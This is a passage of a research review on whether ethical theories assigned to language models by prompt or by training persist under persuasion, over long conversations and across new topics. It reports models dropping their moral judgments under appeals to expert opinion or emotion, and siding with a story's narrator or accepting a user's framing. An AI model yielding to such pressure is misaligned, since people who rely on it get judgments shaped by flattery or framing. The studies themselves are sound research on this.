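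Newer models also change their answers as a conversation grows. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) covers GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, among others, and uses moral principles from Michael Sandel's book *Justice*. Both the models' stated beliefs and their behavior shifted.

### Do models keep the theory they named?

In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) came closer to testing whether a model keeps using the same ethical theory, but they let the models choose their own theories instead of assigning them. They asked GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to reason through 1,200 moral scenarios in four steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five theories according to how much the reasoning drew on each. The theories were Kantian deontology, act utilitarianism, Aristotelian virtue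 ethics and two theories that base morality on agreement.

The same theory had the most points at all four steps in only 16% to 18% of cases. These low figures may exaggerate how changeable the models are, because the leading theory at a step often received only about 35 points, and a small difference in emphasis could put another one ahead. Still, models that aren't assigned a theory rarely reason from a single one, so to follow an ethical framing prompt they have to keep up something they don't ordinarily do.

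For the persuasion test, the researchers took 20 cases in which Llama or Qwen had kept one leading theory and 20 in which the leading theory had changed. They showed the model its judgment and the theory it had named, presented a challenge, and asked whether its judgment had changed. They did this with three kinds of challenge for each case.

| Challenge | Judgment changed, one leading theory | Judgment changed, several leading theories |
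|---|---|---|
| Claims about consequences | 40% | 80% |
| Appeal to expert opinion | 95% | 100% |
| Appeal to emotion | 70% | 85% |
| All three | 68% | 88% |

Judgments were therefore somewhat firmer when the models reasoned from one theory, but even these changed about two-thirds of the time. The difference between the groups is less certain than the overall p-value of 0.015 suggests, because that comparison treats 120 answers as independent when they come from 40 cases. The p-value for the claims about consequences is 0.024, which would miss the usual threshold after correcting for the three kinds of challenge tested. The cases with several leading theories may also have been harder, and that difficulty could explain both the mixed reasoning and the changed judgments. The researchers also ran this test in their activation-steering setup, on compressed copies of the two models, so the rates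 may not hold for the ordinary versions.

The percentages count changed judgments. The prompt also included a question about whether the named theory had changed, but a changed judgment isn't enough to tell. One challenge was a claim that studies favored the choice that maximizes overall welfare. A utilitarian who believed this would have to reconsider to apply the theory correctly, but a Kantian would have no reason to change their judgment. Each theory therefore needs a challenge that its followers should reject, such as an appeal to total welfare for a Kantian or an appeal to family loyalty for an act utilitarian.

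The appeals to expert opinion were weak tests for another reason. They cited a well-known philosopher and a panel of ethicists from famous universities, but the advice could be as vague as a call for a nuanced approach. The researchers counted modified judgments as well as reversed ones, so a model could add some nuance and report a change while keeping essentially the same judgment.

In a separate experiment, Huang, Kwak and An did assign theories to six OpenAI models, and compared the models' answers to 100 scenarios with the labels in the source collections. With four-step reasoning, the answers matched the labels 60.8% of the time when the models could draw on any theory and 53.4% when they had to use an assigned one. Without the four steps, the rates were 53.8% and 54.0%. A strict follower of one theory will often disagree with common opinion, so a lower match isn't a failure. The drop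 suggests that an assigned theory changes the verdicts of models that reason step by step, but the experiment ended after one answer, so it couldn't show how long the effect lasts.

### Prompted personas fade over long conversations

Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, measured how well persona prompts last. They told GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B to play a student with moderate or severe ADHD. The student described the school day to a friend, played by another model, over 28 turns. After every four turns, four models that had not seen the persona rated the latest part of the conversation on 18 symptoms from an established psychological scale.

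The symptoms became less noticeable as the conversations went on, even though the persona remained in the system prompt. The researchers tried several kinds of reminder, each of which applied only to the student's next reply:

- repeating the full persona reduced the rate of drift by 35% to 38%
- a fixed two-sentence reminder to stay in character reduced it by 22% to 27%
- a new instruction that named the symptoms that had faded reduced it by 87%

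None of them stopped the drift completely. The last figure probably makes those instructions look more effective than they are, because the model that wrote them could see the scores on the same 18 symptoms the researchers used to measure the drift.

A utilitarian prompt might fade faster or more slowly than an ADHD persona, because an ethical theory is a standard for judging acts and the persona is a pattern of behavior. But one explanation for the drift applies to any system prompt. Models may give the prompt less weight as the conversation after it grows. Huang and colleagues' utilitarian prompt is 20 words long, so after 28 turns of 75 words each, it would make up about 1% of the text. A model's attention to a passage isn't simply proportional to the passage's length, but the model has more and more other text to attend to. This matters especially if, as Xu and Sun concluded, an ethical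 instruction works from its own position in the text.

Earlier experiments give conflicting results on how far models drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes one in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. *ContextEcho* (2026) mentions another in which drift leveled off within 8 to 10 turns, and a third in which larger models drifted more. A utilitarian prompt might keep part of its effect indefinitely if drift levels off, but otherwise scores from a new conversation are a poor guide to the model's answers at the fiftieth turn.

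The topic of conversation also matters. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked an internal measure of how closely three open models kept to their default assistant persona. The models drifted from that persona most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy, and generally stayed close to it in conversations about coding. An argument about utilitarianism may therefore be one of the harder settings for a stable persona. However, the study followed the default persona, and a prompted one could behave differently.

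Repeating the questionnaire at the end of a long conversation might not reveal that a model has stopped applying its assigned view. Leins and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still gave answers that fitted their persona when asked directly, although their spontaneous behavior no longer did. A model could likewise advise a user to put family first and, a few turns later, rate every Loyalty item as an act utilitarian would. Researchers would have to score the advice as well as the ratings to detect this.

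### Training a model on one theory

Training changes a model's weights, so its effect doesn't depend on an instruction that later text can weaken. Del Pinal and colleagues trained copies of Mistral 7B on the three theories, starting from a version that had been trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse harmful requests. They called each theory's set of ten principles a constitution and added a fourth constitution for a subordinate agent that accepts its goals from humans.

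Under all four constitutions, the revised answer to a question about how to ruin a coworker's reputation was a refusal. The consequentialist answer cited the damage this would cause, while the deontological answer cited the coworker's dignity and rights. Each copy learned from 500 such answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. The harmful requests covered many subjects in broad training and only one, either harassment or illegal activity, in narrow training.

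The researchers then presented 360 statements about ethics and asked each copy whether it would say them. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer supported the theory in question, and the table gives the percentage that did. The last column is for deference to authority.

| Constitution | Harmful requests in training | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
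| None | none | 63 | 61 | 93 | 57 |
| Consequentialist | broad | 13 | 82 | 72 | 43 |
| Consequentialist | harassment | 32 | 84 | 76 | 38 |
| Consequentialist | illegal activity | 56 | 75 | 86 | 45 |
| Deontological | broad | 63 | 16 | 80 | 53 |
| Deontological | harassment | 96 | 35 | 89 | 53 |
| Deontological | illegal activity | 94 | 60 | 96 | 55 |
| Virtue-ethical | broad | 69 | 59 | 90 | 45 |
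| Virtue-ethical | harassment | 65 | 47 | 95 | 47 |
| Virtue-ethical | illegal activity | 60 | 69 | 91 | 53 |
| Subordinate | broad | 30 | 25 | 42 | 33 |
| Subordinate | harassment | 79 | 60 | 89 | 68 |
| Subordinate | illegal activity | 73 | 72 | 94 | 63 |

Before training, the model supported deontology and utilitarianism about equally. After broad consequentialist training, one copy of the model supported utilitarianism 69 points more than deontology. After broad deontological training, another copy supported deontology 47 points more than utilitarianism. None of the training examples resembled the test statements, so the copies had learned something more general than how to refuse particular requests.

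Broad deontological training did this without raising support for deontology, which stayed at 63%. It cut support for utilitarianism from 61% to 16%. Explicit disagreement with deontology fell from 26% to 12%, but more answers became noncommittal. A researcher who checked only whether support for the named theory rose would miss such effects.

Del Pinal and colleagues summarize each copy with a score that takes the rival views into account. If $\Delta_{\text{own}}$ is the change in support for the copy's own theory, and $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ are the changes for the other three categories, the score is

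$$V = \Delta_{\text{own}} - \frac{\Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \Delta_3}{3}.$$

With broad consequentialist training, support for utilitarianism rose by 21 points and support for the other three categories fell by an average of 28.1 points, so $V$ is 49.1. For broad deontological training, $V$ is 20.4, entirely because support for the other categories fell.

Virtue-ethical training had almost no specific effect; the broad version scored -0.4. Before training, the model already supported 93% of the virtue-ethics statements, which left little room for an increase, as with Fairness on the questionnaire. Support for those statements also isn't specific to virtue ethicists, since one of the deontological copies supported 96% of them, more than any copy trained on virtue ethics.

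The broad subordinate copy showed only 33% support for deference to authority, but it explicitly disagreed with just 5% of those statements and avoided taking a position on most of the rest. It was just as evasive about the other theories.

### How well did narrow training generalize?

All the copies trained on a single topic gave far fewer harmful answers. Before training, the model gave harmful answers to 92% of 240 test requests. Training on harassment alone reduced that rate to between 19% and 36%, depending on the constitution, and training on illegal activity alone reduced it to between 10% and 19%. Harmful answers about chemical and biological weapons fell from 98% to between 32% and 44%, even though the researchers had filtered that subject out of the harassment examples.

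Refusals don't distinguish between the theories, however, because all four constitutions recommend them. Results on the statements varied more. The consequentialist copy trained on harassment kept a gap of 52 points between utilitarianism and deontology, but training on illegal activity left a gap of only 19. For the deontological copies, the gaps in the other direction were 61 and 34 points. How well a theory carried over to new subjects therefore depended on the training examples as well as the theory. Laws are rules, so answers about breaking them may have encouraged respect for rules even when the stated reasons were about consequences.

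These results also show more than a questionnaire could, because the judge, Claude, considered the model's reasons. A consequentialist copy agreed that it should develop virtues such as courage and patience, but its reason was that doing so leads to good outcomes, so Claude did not count this as support for virtue ethics.

The experiment tests whether a trained view spreads to new subjects, not whether it lasts. Nobody argued with the copies, gave them a prompt for a rival theory or held a long conversation with them. The copies are also all versions of one small model from 2023.

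### Training a model to argue for any theory

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, on five ethical theories at once: Kantian deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature and asked the model to argue each one from each assigned perspective. The model wrote eight answers to every prompt and then judged them against each other in pairs. Training made the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that won.

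The researchers aimed to improve moral judgment by rewarding good arguments. They tested the trained model on moral scenarios, requests for advice and fables, none of which they had used in training. They also tested the untrained model with four chosen examples of good answers in its prompt.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Untrained, with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
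| Advice was indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not tested |

The scenarios in the first row are the ambiguous ones from MoralChoice, the collection Huang and colleagues used for their persuasion experiment. After training, the model made firmer choices, but it was no less likely to take the narrator's side and somewhat more likely to accept the premises of a question. The fable results got slightly worse. People who argue with a model often redescribe the situation, so a model that rarely changes its choice when the options swap places could still be easy to persuade in conversation.

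The greater consistency didn't extend to every task either. When the trained model compared pairs of arguments written by people, its preference depended on their order more often than before training (38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%). This is a good reason to measure the stability of an ethical framing prompt on several tasks, rather than only repeating the questionnaire with the answer scale reversed.

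Training made the model more forceful in arguing for assigned theories without committing it to any of them. It used words such as "must" and "should" more often whichever theory the prompt assigned, but specifically Kantian vocabulary became rarer even under Kantian prompts, falling from 21.9 to 18.9 words per 1,000. The model could win by arguing well for any of the five theories, so it had no incentive to favor one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a theory is hard to train into a model.

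### A character in the prompt or a character from training?

There are two ways to understand what these prompts and training methods change. On the role-play account, a model plays whichever character its text describes, so a prompt about a utilitarian produces a utilitarian's answers until later text suggests a different character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* includes a related argument from 2025 that even the default assistant is an underspecified fictional character, whose details the model fills in with patterns from its training data.

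On the other account, training selects a lasting character that prompts only partly override. This account builds on the persona selection model, a hypothesis that Del Pinal and colleagues set out to test. It holds that a model learns to simulate many characters while learning to predict text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them. The hypothesis doesn't determine how firmly the model keeps that character, since a model could have a well-defined default and still drop it as soon as a prompt describes someone else.

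The fading personas are a problem for the simplest version of the role-play account, because the symptoms faded even though the description of the student stayed in the prompt. A pull back towards a default character would explain this, and also why personas with few symptoms hardly drifted in earlier work, though those personas also had fewer symptoms to lose. But a defender of the role-play account can reply that the conversation is also part of the text the model works from, and that once the model has written several focused, attentive replies, these also describe a character without severe ADHD.

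Del Pinal and colleagues' results fit the idea of a trained character well. Training on a few hundred refusals changed how the model responded to statements about moral theory, even though no prompt named a theory. The results are also consistent with the role-play account, since training could change which character a model plays by default. The two accounts differ on what would happen if a copy trained on consequentialism received a Kantian prompt. If it answered like any other model given that prompt, its trained character would have been only a default, but if it still leaned towards consequences, the prompt would have only partly overridden the training.

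The persuasion results don't show much about whether the model has a lasting character. Claude 3 Haiku changed its answers on ambiguous scenarios and kept them on clear ones, as a lasting character with some strong views might. But the arithmetic of odds predicts the same pattern, because an equal shift in odds changes a probability near 50% more than one near 0% or 100%. The role-play account would fit either result, since the conversation could cast the model as someone who listens to reason or as someone who sticks to their principles.

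The Gemma results count somewhat against a strong version of the lasting-character account. Four examples in a prompt changed most of the measures more than training did, and much more for the measure of the user's framing. But this training rewarded good arguments and didn't try to instill a character, so it is a weak test of whether a trained character can resist a prompt.

On balance, the evidence suggests that training sets a starting point, that prompts can move a model away from it, and that long conversations can weaken the prompt's effect. How much of a trained ethical view survives a contrary prompt is still unknown.

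### Prompting and training on the same test

No study appears to compare an ethical framing prompt with training on the same theory, using the same model and test, though two come close. In one, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared prompting with training on the same Gemma model, but their prompts contained worked examples and didn't assign a theory. Random examples also reduced the influence of option order, to 4.3%, so some of the effect had little to do with the examples' content. But only the chosen examples made the model less likely to take the narrator's side.

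*Open Character Training* (2025) compares system prompts, activation steering and two kinds of training as ways to give a model a character. The researchers tried to break each character by telling the model, for example, to stop role-playing and respond naturally, then used a classifier to check whether its answers still showed the character. They favor training over steering partly because they had to tune the steering strength by hand. The same test would be useful for assigned ethical theories, although telling a model to drop a role is different from giving it reasons to abandon a moral view.

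Del Pinal and colleagues' copies would make a direct comparison possible. Researchers could give the questionnaire to the consequentialist and deontological copies with no prompt, with a utilitarian prompt and with a Kantian one. Write $F_C(s)$ and $F_D(s)$ for the two copies' scores on one foundation under prompt $s$, and $\varnothing$ for no prompt. The share of the trained difference that survives the prompt is

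$$r(s) = \frac{F_C(s) - F_D(s)}{F_C(\varnothing) - F_D(\varnothing)}.$$

For example, without a prompt, the consequentialist copy might score 2.5 on Fairness and the deontological copy 4.0. With the utilitarian prompt, they might score 2.4 and 2.6. Then $r$ is -0.2 divided by -1.5, or about 0.13, so the prompt would have removed most of the difference that training made. A value near 1 would mean that the prompt had left that difference almost unchanged.

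Repeating the measurement after 10, 20 and 30 turns of argument would test how long the prompt's effect lasts. If $r$ started near 0 and rose again, the trained views would be returning as the prompt's effect faded. If it stayed near 0 while both copies moved away from utilitarian answers, the arguments would have changed them in much the same way, regardless of their training.
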